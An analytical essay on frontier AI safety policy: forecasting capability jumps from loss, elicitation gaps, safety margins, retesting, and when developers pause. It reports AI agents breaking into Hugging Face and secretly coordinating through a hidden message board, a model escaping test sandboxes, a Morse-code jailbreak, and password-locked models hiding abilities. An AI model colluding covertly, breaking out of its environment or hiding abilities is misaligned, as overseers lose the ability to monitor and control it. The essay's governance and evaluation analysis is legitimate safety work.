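They disagree mainly about how much a developer can improve a model without better pre-training. OpenAI's recent history suggests that the improvement can be large. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being nearly three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training. Larsen and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project think it plausible that today's pre-trained models are already good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Pachocki can point out that loss has since begun to fall again, starting with GPT-5.3, and that the breakthroughs in mathematics came with a much better predictor. Pre-training and later training evidently both contribute. Ivanov's estimate of roughly half each is the best available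 for open models, though his confidence interval is wide.

A developer could also influence the measurement. According to oaoage's account of Kaplan's argument, the test format and the company's training method both affect the loss. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, as do Larsen and colleagues. Such a model could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to some tokens that occur. An auditor would notice that trick immediately but might miss a subtler one.

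### Changes of pace

Scaling laws describe how loss changes with compute, not with time. Developers also need to estimate how fast progress will be so they can prepare safeguards in time, and that speed depends on how much a company spends and how fast its methods improve.

Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's figures for METR. They fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models, leaving out a newer internal one. Until early 2026, loss fell by about 0.022 a year. From February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. If the new rate continued, a developer would take about five or six months to get from a loss of 0.76 to the range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities. This is a rough guide at best, because the faster line is fitted to only nine months of data.

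Part of the acceleration could come from how OpenAI measured it. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI forecasting, suspects the curve's shape is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to using a small amount of test data. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which can alter the loss per token, though this came well before the acceleration. Ord has also criticised measuring loss on code, because recent models train more heavily on code and might improve faster on it than on other material. Ivanov's results count against that explanation, at least for open models, because his estimates barely changed when he measured loss on web pages or other material instead.

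Such changes can mislead regulators as well as forecasters. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws planned in the United States, the European Union, Britain and China mostly assumed that more capable models would come from bigger pre-training runs. He saw growing evidence that this approach was "hitting a wall" and that companies were turning to reasoning instead. His warning held up well for OpenAI's models that year, but by the following spring pre-training was improving faster than at any time since GPT-3.5.

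An observer who used training compute to predict these developments would have underestimated the models' abilities. Faisal reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10^26 operations, according to Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company. That put them below the compute threshold in California's Senate Bill 53. Outsiders had assumed the runs were much larger.

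### Unforeseeable or just not forecast

Whether someone could have foreseen a crossing depends on what they could measure. OpenAI has tracked its loss privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), and published the figures only in November 2026. Outsiders therefore could not have known in the spring that its pre-training was suddenly improving much faster. By the time OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra in August, it had probably seen several months of unusually rapid gains. It had reason to expect the next model to be a bigger step than the last, but it could not have predicted from those gains that Astra would be so good at breaking out of a browser.

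The arrival of reasoning models in 2024 was similar. Nobody could have inferred it from the trend in public test scores, but the companies training the models could watch them improve. Reinforcement learning produces many checkpoints, and a developer can test each one. A developer that tests only the finished model may be surprised, mostly because it didn't test earlier.

Exactly which ability will appear at which level of loss is the hardest thing to forecast, and people are often genuinely surprised. The pattern may still have been predictable, even though Yudkowsky remarked that nobody predicted it. OpenAI kept the losses secret, so few people could try, and those few may never have written a forecast down. With measurements of partial progress, they might at least have predicted that a model was getting close to finding and exploiting serious flaws without help, even if they were wrong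 about the month.

Developers' public forecasts are often too vague to check. Anthropic's warning about ASL-3 proved right and OpenAI's expectation about revising its framework proved wrong, but neither company gave a probability or a date, so we can infer little from these statements about how well either company forecasts.

Marin's prediction of 2.252 was easy to check because it was a number published before the run. A developer could publish similar predictions about dangerous abilities. Before each large run, it could record the loss it expects, the range of scores it expects on each test, and the chance that the model will cross a threshold. The ranges would be wide, especially for long tasks on which small errors multiply. The predictions would still be useful, because a developer that estimated a one in five chance of a crossing could hardly claim afterwards that it was unforeseeable,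 and would have a reason to prepare the safeguards before the run.

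## Abilities found after training, and the size of the safety margin

Test results describe what a model did under particular conditions. A few months later, the same model may do much better because somebody has written a better prompt, connected it to new tools or trained it a little further. The elicitation gap is the difference between what the tests showed and what the model can do with improvements like these. Developers try to narrow the gap by testing harder. They also set their warning thresholds below the level of ability that worries them, to leave a safety margin for whatever the tests missed. The size of the margin they need depends on how large the gap can be.

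### How a finished model can improve

The easiest improvements come from changing the prompt. A model often answers better if the user first shows it a few solved examples or asks it to reason step by step. Tools make up for weaknesses such as arithmetic or knowledge of recent events. A scaffold can split a long job into parts, assign them to copies of the model and record what has failed.

Extra computing time helps too. Suppose a model writes a working exploit once in every 50 attempts on average. A tester who tries ten times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no success. An attacker who tries 200 times has a 98 per cent chance of at least one, and can run the exploits to find out which ones work.

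The last method is fine-tuning, a short period of further training on examples of the task. It needs access to the weights or to a fine-tuning service, but it can change a model's behaviour far more reliably than a prompt can.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI abilities, treats a claim about a model's abilities as a claim about one test set-up if it doesn't say how those abilities were elicited. A model may score below its ability in tests for several reasons, so the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) lists an unexpectedly low score as a possible reason to test more thoroughly.

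Some abilities are discovered only after release. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) gives the example of a system that consistently explained how to build bombs if the user asked in Morse code. The system already had the knowledge, and its training to refuse did not extend to Morse code. A developer that had tested a version without refusals would have found the knowledge, but might still have missed that the safeguard failed in Morse code. The same document concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability.

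### Measuring the gains in training compute

It is hard to compare a better prompt that adds ten points on a mathematics test with a web browser that adds five on a test of general knowledge. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with compute C and measure its score with the improvement. Then they estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the improvement would need to reach the same score:

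compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have done.

The researchers took all their evidence from published papers, looking for cases where a small model with an improvement had beaten a larger one without it. In one, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 answers to each mathematical word problem, and a second copy, trained to recognise correct solutions, chose the best. Together they outscored a model with 175 billion parameters that had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the improvement was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

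| Improvement | Type of test | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | facts, mathematics and dates | over 20 | about 0.1% | unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning | many subjects | over 9 | none | 10 times |
| Agent scaffold | programming | over 10 | none | about 80 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | mathematical word problems | over 26 | about 0.05% | 200 times |
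| Training on carefully cleaned scientific text | mathematics | over 67 | about 10% | unchanged |

Most improvements in the survey had a gain above 5, and many had a gain above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training. The compute for training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, which few organisations could afford. Far more people could pay for a scaffold or a short period of fine-tuning.

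The individual figures are rough. Some of the large models in the comparisons had trained on too little data for their size, which made the improvements look larger than they were. The gain from step-by-step reasoning was much lower when the researchers recalculated it with data from other models. People who publish a method also tend to choose tests on which it does well. A very high gain may only mean that extra training compute does little for that test. For example, one method of estimation gave a gain of 1.2 million for fine-tuning combined with majority voting on a mathematics test, which the researchers considered implausible.

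The gains are also specific to particular tasks. A calculator that improves a model's arithmetic as much as a 20-fold increase in compute does nothing for its knowledge of viruses. Davidson and colleagues suspect that each added improvement brings less than the one before, so multiplying the gains from several improvements would probably overstate their combined effect. A fivefold gain in a dangerous field is therefore a reasonable working figure for a safety margin, but nobody has shown that it is an upper limit.

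Testers now routinely use many of the improvements in the survey, so the remaining gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. But the researchers predicted in 2023 that people would keep finding new improvements, and the first reasoning models came out in 2024.

### Recovering hidden abilities

When a model fails a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may not have found the right way to ask. Real examples are hard to study because nobody knows what the model could have done. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained models to answer well if the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise, then tried to recover the good answers without using the password.

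For programming, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate one with 1 billion. They also tested mathematics, multiple-choice questions and explanations of faults in code. They used separate sets of problems to hide the ability, recover it and measure the result, so that a model could not do well by memorising answers.

In tasks with long answers, fine-tuning on a single good worked example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, although multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. When the researchers had hidden both programming and mathematics in one model, fine-tuning on examples from one subject helped to unlock the other, often even when each had its own password.

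When the examples were poor answers from a weaker model, fine-tuning recovered only part of the ability, however many examples the researchers used. They pointed out that this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, which had used answers from an earlier Claude to draw out dangerous abilities.

When no good examples were available, the researchers tried reinforcement learning. In one version, they had the model write 640 answers, trained it on the best 64, and repeated this for 50 rounds. The method recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining faults. It did much worse in mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution to reinforce.

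These results suggest that testers can trust fine-tuning more in some fields than in others. In cybersecurity, a computer can check whether an exploit works, so testers can use reinforcement learning if the model succeeds at least occasionally. Testers cannot carry out a plan for a biological weapon or easily check it, so they depend on experts' examples and judgement. The hardest case is an ability beyond that of any human expert, because nobody can write the examples.

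The hidden abilities in this experiment were probably easier to recover than naturally hidden ones would be. The researchers had trained each model to perform well at the task just before hiding the skill, and a password is a very simple way to hide it. In a separate experiment with tiny models that had the password from the start of training, the researchers needed two to four times as many examples to recover the skill. The study also doesn't cover what a model could do with new tools, or after enough further training to teach it something new.

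### Evidence from newer models

Later work confirms that the gap exists but provides less evidence about its size. For example, OpenAI's large gain from GPT-4o to o3 took a long stage of reinforcement learning, so it does not show what an outsider could achieve cheaply.

Astra's attacks on a browser and an operating system came in trials led by experts, which suggests that automated tests may not be enough. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), OpenAI's report on Astra also recorded a substantial decline in how well people could monitor the model's reasoning. When a model fails a test, its written reasoning can show whether it misunderstood the task or lacked a tool. If that reasoning becomes less informative, testers will find it harder to tell what to fix before they try again.

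Developers have responded by tying their testing effort to the effort they expect from attackers. Anthropic's 2025 policy required researchers to test model versions without safety training and to consider what a realistic attacker could achieve with scaffolding, fine-tuning and expert prompts. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave another developer's similar rule 75 per cent, a high mark for that assessment, but noted that the company had not said what resources it assumed attackers would have or how much compute it would spend on fine-tuning. Without those details, an outsider cannot tell whether the testers tried as hard as an attacker would.

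### Anthropic's 2023 rule

An alert threshold is a test result that gives warning before a model reaches the capability threshold. The safety margin is the distance between the two thresholds. It is meant to cover both the progress a model makes before the next test and the abilities that the last test failed to draw out.

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. Effective compute is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method makes a model as good as one trained the old way with twice the compute, the model's effective compute is doubled. Anthropic aimed to set its alerts at a sixth of the level that concerned it. It also promised to test every three months, to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

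Call the capability threshold 1, which puts the alert at 1/6, or about 0.17. Suppose a model is just below the alert when Anthropic tests it. Training continues, and the next test comes when effective compute has grown fourfold:

4 × 1/6 ≈ 0.67

The model is now at two thirds of the threshold, and a further 1.5-fold increase would bring it to the threshold. Anthropic intended this margin to let training continue while the testers worked. If effective compute grows in proportion to training time, a model that reaches the alert on day 15 will reach the second test on day 60 and the threshold on day 90, which gives the testers 30 days.

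This should be enough for most tests. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons with earlier models take days, and that tests for particular dangerous skills take a few days to a couple of weeks. Realistic simulations of an attack can take much longer. Anthropic's later policy allowed about a month for comprehensive testing and the resulting decision, which would take all the remaining time in this example.

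The calculation so far assumes that the tests drew out everything the model could do. Now suppose that after the second test somebody discovers a scaffold worth a fivefold increase in compute:

5 × 0.67 ≈ 3.3

The model is at more than three times the threshold. The second test would have triggered the alert, so the rule would have required Anthropic to pause training unless stronger safeguards were ready. But the weights already exist, and anyone who stole them could use the new scaffold as easily as Anthropic could.

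A model that Anthropic had cleared at the first test would have started just below 1/6 of the threshold, so a fivefold gain would take it to about 0.83 of the threshold. The sixfold margin therefore protected released models fairly well against a gain of that size, but a twentyfold gain would put even a cleared model at about 3.3 times the threshold.

Anthropic had reduced this risk by defining a model as dangerous if it could reach the threshold after any known improvement that cost less than 1 per cent as much as its training. Most of the fine-tuning in Davidson and colleagues' survey would have met that limit. One per cent of a large modern run of 3.6 × 10^25 operations is slightly more compute than it took to train GPT-3. The company's testers could look for such improvements in advance, so the margin had to cover only techniques that nobody had yet found or that the testers had failed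 to try.

Some of the safety margin came from how the tests were scored. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10 per cent of attempts, and treated an evaluation as triggered if the model passed half the tasks. The 10 per cent threshold is sensible when an attacker can try repeatedly, since 20 attempts at that success rate give an 88 per cent chance of at least one success.

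The rule's main weakness was how it measured effective compute. Anthropic proposed to use measures such as loss, which miss most of what happens in reinforcement learning, so a developer could have improved a model greatly without the measured compute rising fourfold. The three-month test was supposed to catch such changes, but it depended on elapsed time, and a model can change a great deal in three months.

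### What replaced the rule

Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024. In its current policy's changelog, it explains that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine precisely how large the margin should be. Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but extended the three-month interval to six months, because the shorter interval had led teams to run frequent tests rather than thorough ones.

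Anthropic had to argue that each model was far enough from the threshold, instead of relying on a fixed margin. By May 2025, it was asking whether a model was unlikely to reach the threshold "absent surprising advances" in improvements that a moderately resourced group could use. Testers had to allow for someone stealing the model and improving it in the following months, and to informally forecast how much its results would rise before the next round of testing. If a model was just below the threshold, the official responsible for the policy could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase in effective compute until the stricter safeguards were in place.

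This described what Anthropic knew more honestly, and it let testers treat a model with unusual strengths differently from an ordinary one. But "far enough" is harder to check than "a sixth". Anthropic could tell that it had finished a round of tests three days late only because its policy set a deadline. Even if a fixed margin is partly a guess, outsiders can at least ask whether the company kept to it.

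Since February 2026, Anthropic's policy has centred on risk reports, which the company publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all the models Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. The company must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those already analysed, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The timing of these extra analyses therefore depends on judgements about ability and risk, while the regular reports are due whatever those judgements are.

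Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) describes "early warning evaluations" for each dangerous ability and an alert threshold meant to show that a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Unlike Anthropic, Google DeepMind never tied its alerts to a fixed multiple. Test scores, expert opinion and other evidence can all contribute to an alert. If progress speeds up, Google may run the tests more often or lower the alert thresholds.

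Google's margin has the same purpose as the one in Anthropic's first policy, but Google defines it by what it must achieve and leaves its size open. This suits a field whose pace changes, as it did when developers began to rely on reasoning. The April 2026 version also added a lower set of levels for some dangers, so the company can apply lighter measures before a model nears the most serious ones.

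Google can also move an alert threshold after a model has reached it, if its experts conclude that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. Some flexibility is necessary, because an alert that every new model triggers is useless. Anthropic's 2023 policy also allowed this, but required the company to design new tests and update its published policy before training could continue. That requirement gave outsiders a chance to notice if the company was dismissing alerts without good reason.

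Google assumes that outsiders may work much harder than its own testers to draw out a dangerous ability, except in AI research. It doesn't expect anyone to put much more effort than Google itself into using AI to speed up that research, so it can also look at how much its models are helping its own staff. This is a good way to avoid an elicitation gap, since employees have good reason to get the most out of the models. But the evidence arrives late, because a model must already be in use before it can speed up anyone's work.

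### How wide the margin should be

If a developer wants to be sure that a model stays below the threshold until the next test, even if someone finds a better way to elicit it, the margin has to cover both kinds of growth:

margin ≥ growth between tests × later elicitation gain

With tests at every fourfold increase, a sixfold margin covers an elicitation gain of only 1.5. To cover a gain of 5, the margin would have to be 20. The cost is an earlier alarm. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's own example of a normal pace, the alarm would come this long before a model really reached the threshold:

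| Later elicitation gain | Tests at every fourfold increase | Tests at every twofold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | margin of 6, about 10 months early | margin of 3, about 6 months early |
| 5 | margin of 20, about 16 months early | margin of 10, about 13 months early |
| 20 | margin of 80, about 2 years early | margin of 40, about 20 months early |

Testing twice as often halves the necessary margin, which at this pace brings the alarm about four months closer to the real crossing. Anthropic's 2023 policy suggested that more dangerous levels might need a test at every doubling. But at ninefold growth a doubling takes less than four months, close to the interval that Anthropic later found too short for thorough work. A rushed test can increase the necessary margin more than the shorter interval reduces it, because poor elicitation widens the gap that the margin has to cover. Better automation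 would make it easier to test both often and thoroughly.

A developer that has to act fully on an early alarm has less compute for useful work. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to its use of compute. With a fixed number of chips, that means about 17 per cent less useful work. If a margin of 80 triggered such monitoring two years before any model needed it, the company would lose about a third of a year's work on the affected systems. Stricter filters also block some users' legitimate research.

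People tend to stop taking an alarm seriously after it has repeatedly sounded without any danger, and managers may press for a higher alert threshold. Davidson and colleagues accept that a buffer makes sense but do not say how large it should be. Their figures point to a margin well above 6 for untried techniques. But a gain of 20 across a whole area of risk seems unlikely if the developer has already tested the model with the best available tools and fine-tuning.

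The developer can also base its response on how close the model is to the threshold. An alarm at a twentieth of the threshold might lead it only to improve its tests and start preparing safeguards, while an alarm at a third might lead it to add protection against theft. This makes a wide margin much less burdensome, because the developer takes the most disruptive measures only when a model gets close. Protection against theft should come first, since a developer can change the filters on its own service later but cannot add them to a stolen copy.

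A wider margin is a poor substitute for good testing, because its size is only a guess about what the tests missed. A developer that has never tried fine-tuning the model, or has let it attempt each task only once, has no published figure to use in setting the margin.

### When to test a released model again

The simplest reason to retest is a change to the model. Before Google releases a later version outside the company, it checks whether that version has meaningful new abilities or performs materially better. If so, and if the change could undermine Google's earlier argument that the risk was acceptable, the company does another full assessment. It runs the first check on various versions at the end of a period of post-training, using general tests and sometimes shortened versions of its early-warning tests.

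That check can miss improvements made outside the company. Customers may build better scaffolds while the weights stay the same, and a rule that requires tests only for new versions would never cover this. Google says it also learns from monitoring its models in use. Anthropic's older rule dealt with the problem more directly by requiring a new assessment after six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. Anthropic used a time period because it had no good way to measure the improvements themselves.

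Six months was a reasonable interval in 2024 but looks long now. OpenAI released its first model with High cyber abilities in February 2026 and six months later could not rule out that Astra was Critical. Those were different models, so the comparison does not show how fast a model improves after release. But a new model can help people write better scaffolds for an old one, and techniques that work on the new model may also work on older ones.

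A better interval between tests would depend on how close the model was to the threshold when last tested. If improvements in elicitation were equivalent to a fivefold increase in compute each year, a model with a twofold margin could reach the threshold in about five months, and one with a sixfold margin in about 13. The first model would need another test within a few months, while the second could wait most of a year. Nobody has established the actual annual rate. Davidson and colleagues suggested researching it because it would help developers decide how large a margin to keep.

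Some events should prompt a new test regardless of the schedule. A published technique that greatly improves one model is a reason to try it on others with similar abilities. Developers should also retest a model when there is evidence that customers are doing something the original tests suggested was impossible, or when a new fine-tuning service lets users change the model in ways they couldn't at release. Anthropic's 2023 policy required teams of experts to attack every form in which the company offered a highly capable model, including fine-tuning.

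Developers can start by testing the most capable model still in use with the best new techniques, rather than repeating every test on every old model. If it stays well below the threshold, weaker models of the same kind probably do too. This reasoning fails for specialised models. A model trained mainly on biological data, for example, may be weak in general but dangerous in its own field.

Retesting is most useful when the developer can still act on the result. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add a filter, limit access or withdraw the model. It can also watch for customers who are building something dangerous, and Davidson and colleagues suggest such monitoring could justify a smaller margin. A company that has published the weights can do none of this with the copies people have downloaded. Its margin at release has to cover every improvement that outsiders will make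 for as long as the model remains useful to them.

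## What a developer must do once a crossing is found

A test may reveal a crossing during training, before anyone outside the company knows the model exists, or later, when customers are already using it. In either case the developer has to decide what to stop, what to protect and what can continue. Frameworks often use a single word for these decisions, such as "pause" or "halt", but each choice reduces a different danger.

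### The possible responses

| Response | Danger it reduces | Danger that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Stop training | The model becomes still more capable | Theft or misuse of existing copies |
| Stop internal use | The model or a member of staff does harm from inside the company | Theft |
| Secure the weights | Theft | Harm by the model while it is running |
| Delete the weights | Any further use or theft of the company's copies | Copies already stolen, or a repeat of the training run |
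| Withhold or limit release | Misuse by customers | Theft, and harm from inside the company |
| Continue under stronger safeguards | Whatever the safeguards cover | Whatever they miss |

Stopping training leaves the model as dangerous as it was when it crossed the threshold. The latest checkpoint is still on the company's computers, where someone could steal or misuse it. But stopping keeps the model from becoming more capable while the company assesses it, which matters most when its abilities are rising fast.

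Training and use are also hard to separate. During reinforcement learning, an agent practises by running code and using software tools, so it can do damage long before training ends. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored code execution in a more restricted form, then reviewed the remaining jobs one at a time to decide which could safely resume.

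A sensible stop still allows testing, but in a more isolated environment than before. A complete ban on internal use would prevent the tests that could settle whether a crossing is real. These tests are risky, however, because testers often switch off the safeguards that normally restrain a model. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI's usual production safeguards were off for testing during the Hugging Face break-in, and that the company believes they would have prevented it.

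Anthropic's 2025 policy treated deletion as a last resort. If even temporary measures could not protect a model adequately, the company would replace the released version with a weaker model and delete any weights it could not secure. Deletion does not affect copies that thieves already have, and it destroys the best evidence of how the ability arose. Encrypting the weights and restricting access to them gives much of the same protection and is reversible.

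Withholding release costs a company sales but lets its research continue. Withholding may be enough when the danger comes mainly from customers, as with a model that helps novices make a known biological weapon. It offers little protection against a model that can break out of its own test environment.

### What the frameworks require

OpenAI's 2025 framework has the strictest wording of the large developers' policies. If a model reaches the Critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement, the company must halt development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Specifying a safeguard only means writing down what it must do, but OpenAI also requires safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development. The company must therefore have the protections in place before it continues.

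OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework doesn't set out a Critical standard. Its detailed lists of safeguards and security controls cover only the High level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 text, called the High standard "super vague" and said it was unclear what level of assurance would suffice.

The halt also depends on someone deciding that a model is Critical. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. It also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without the group's participation. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. So the decision rests largely with people who would have to explain a delay to investors.

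In 2023 Anthropic made a broader commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its models were improving faster than it could put the required safeguards in place. Its 2025 policy allowed temporary protections while the company prepared the full set, but still required it to pause pre-training if a new model was at least as capable as one that needed stronger security and that security was not ready.

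Version 3 of Anthropic's policy, from February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause. According to Axios, the company's reason was that one developer pausing while others went on without strong protections "could result in a world that is less safe". Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if both its lead over its rivals and the risk of catastrophe were significant. Its main commitment became the regular risk reports, in which it argues that its safeguards are adequate for the models it has.

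In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report concluding, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that it did not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in the report. Continuing with safeguards is defensible, because a pause is only a means of keeping risk low. But it shifts the burden of proof to outsiders. Missing safeguards were enough to stop a run under the 2023 promise, whereas the newer policy lets the company continue if it persuades itself that the remaining risk is acceptable, and outsiders must then find the flaw in a long argument.

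An essay on the EA Forum had already accused Anthropic of quietly weakening earlier commitments. The February change is open to a more basic criticism. A promise to stop matters most when competition gives a company a reason to continue, since a company with no rivals would lose little by waiting. Giving up the promise because of competition removes it in exactly the situation where it would have changed the company's behaviour. On the other hand, a company that no longer intends to keep a promise does less harm by withdrawing it openly than by breaking it later.

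Google DeepMind relies less on a single trigger. Its first framework, from 2024, mentioned pausing development as one possible response if a model reached a warning level before protections were ready. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that includes an explicit decision on whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and says the company applies safety and security measures before a model reaches a critical level. The lower levels in version 3.1, called Tracked Capability Levels, follow the same approach. Acting earlier makes a sudden halt less likely to be needed, but the company still judges for itself whether to continue.

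Meta's framework of February 2025 set out two responses. If a model would give significant help towards a catastrophic attack without making it possible, Meta would not release it and would let only a research team use it. If the model would "uniquely enable" such an attack and Meta could not reduce the risk enough, it would stop development. The second response resembles OpenAI's halt, but the word "uniquely" makes Meta's duty to stop depend on what other companies have released.

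### Clauses that relax the duty when rivals go ahead

OpenAI allows itself to lower its required safeguards if another developer creates or releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, and the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI must also acknowledge the change publicly, remain more protective than the other developer, and share information that supports its claim to be more protective.

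The last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, but it only slows one. Suppose safeguards could be scored from 0 to 10, with OpenAI at 8 and a careless rival at 3. OpenAI and every other company with the same clause could drop to just above 3, so the least careful developer would set the standard for all of them. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and a company could easily argue that it meets that condition, because once a dangerous ability is available elsewhere, each additional model seems to add little risk.

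Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause. If a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, but it would then acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. Google DeepMind wrote in 2025 that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Meta needed no separate clause because a model that only matches a rival's no longer counts as unique under its policy.

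Such clauses are hard to apply to a model that a rival is still developing in secret. OpenAI can examine a product that anyone can buy, but it can rarely confirm what another company is training or how well that company guards the weights. A fair reading of "rigorously confirm" would rule out relaxing a halt because of rumours about a competitor's next model.

### The argument for an automatic stop

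Some people think that a company should stop as soon as it finds a crossing at the most dangerous level, without first debating whether to do so. The case for this rests on three premises:

1. The ability is dangerous even if the model never leaves the company.
2. Stopping lowers the danger.
3. The company and the public can bear the cost.

In cybersecurity, there is strong evidence that a model can be dangerous inside the company. OpenAI warned in 2025 that a highly capable and autonomous hacking model might get around the isolation and monitoring the company relies on to control every other risk. In 2026 it built a test of 22 challenges based on software like that in its internal systems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra broke through 10 of them, compared with 1 for its predecessor. The result shows that the first layer of protection was weak, but not that Astra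 could have escaped, because the real systems have further layers.

The Hugging Face break-in shows how long a company can miss what its agents are doing. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI staff said at a security conference that the agents had cooperated for months before the break-in by leaving notes on a message board employees did not know about. A model that does this in a test environment can cause harm even if no customer ever uses it.

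The premise is weaker for biology. A model that could help an expert design a new pathogen is a serious danger if someone steals it or an employee misuses it, but it can't make the pathogen itself. Protecting the weights and limiting who can use the model would remove most of the danger inside the company, unless the model is connected to automated laboratory equipment. AI self-improvement is closer to cybersecurity, because the dangerous activity is the company's own research.

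Stopping may or may not lower the danger, depending on what the developer stops. Turning off agents that have network access removes a direct route to harm within minutes, but halting all development also halts the tests, repairs and safety research needed to resume safely. OpenAI dealt with this by moving its safety and alignment work to the more secure environments first.

The most common objection is that rivals continue. If a careful company stops and a careless one takes the lead, the most capable model in the world may end up with worse protection. The objection is sound as far as it goes, and a company can't answer it by pointing to its own good intentions. A stop lowers the total risk only if

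reduction in the company's own risk > increase in risk from its rivals

Most of the benefit of stopping comes early, while the company is replacing weak controls, but the advantage to rivals grows for as long as the stop lasts. With effective compute growing ninefold a year, a rival that kept working would have about 13 per cent more after three weeks and three times as much after six months. The company that stopped would fall behind by less than this, because it could still improve its methods and build data centres. So the objection is much stronger against an open-ended halt than against one of a few weeks.

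The objection also does not address the danger that a model will break out of a company's own test environment. A rival's carelessness may be a reason to hurry, but it does not make a breakout less damaging or fix anyone's isolation or monitoring. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in remarks reported by Axios that pacing means companies give themselves enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, and need not mean a fixed delay.

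OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer can afford a short stop, though the company wrote of "great cost" and delays to its frontier research. According to Forlini, experts told Fortune that the computing needed to investigate the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, excluding engineering work and lost training time. Continuing can also hurt a developer. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. A longer halt would do more harm, especially to defenders who could use the model to find flaws in their own systems.

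Even if all three premises hold, they support stopping but not necessarily an automatic stop. The argument for making it automatic is that the people who would otherwise decide are under pressure to continue and must decide quickly, with incomplete evidence and a release date close. However, capability thresholds are vague, and false alarms would trigger an automatic stop as readily as real ones.

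OpenAI already uses an automatic stop on a smaller scale. Its monitoring system is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If the alert concerns a likely breach of a critical security boundary and staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Because a false alarm interrupts only one job, this rule avoids most of the objections to a company-wide halt. The case for automatic stops is therefore strongest for activities in which the model can act on real systems, with written conditions for restarting them. It is weaker for development as a whole, because much of that work poses little danger and some of it reduces the danger.

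### Precautions in 2025

The first crossings that led to stronger safeguards did not require developers to stop. Anthropic, for example, launched Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI outlined its plans for stronger safeguards and testing. The following month it launched ChatGPT Agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

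In both cases the main danger was misuse after release, and the company had safeguards ready by the launch date, so it could act on its doubts by accepting some extra filtering. Astra was a harder case because the level it may have reached restricted development itself, and OpenAI's research environments did not yet meet the security standard OpenAI wanted.

### What OpenAI did with Astra

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's view of Astra | Work stopped or resumed |
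|---|---|---|
| From July | No public assessment | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, including some of Astra's |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | It pauses Astra work that does not meet stricter security controls |
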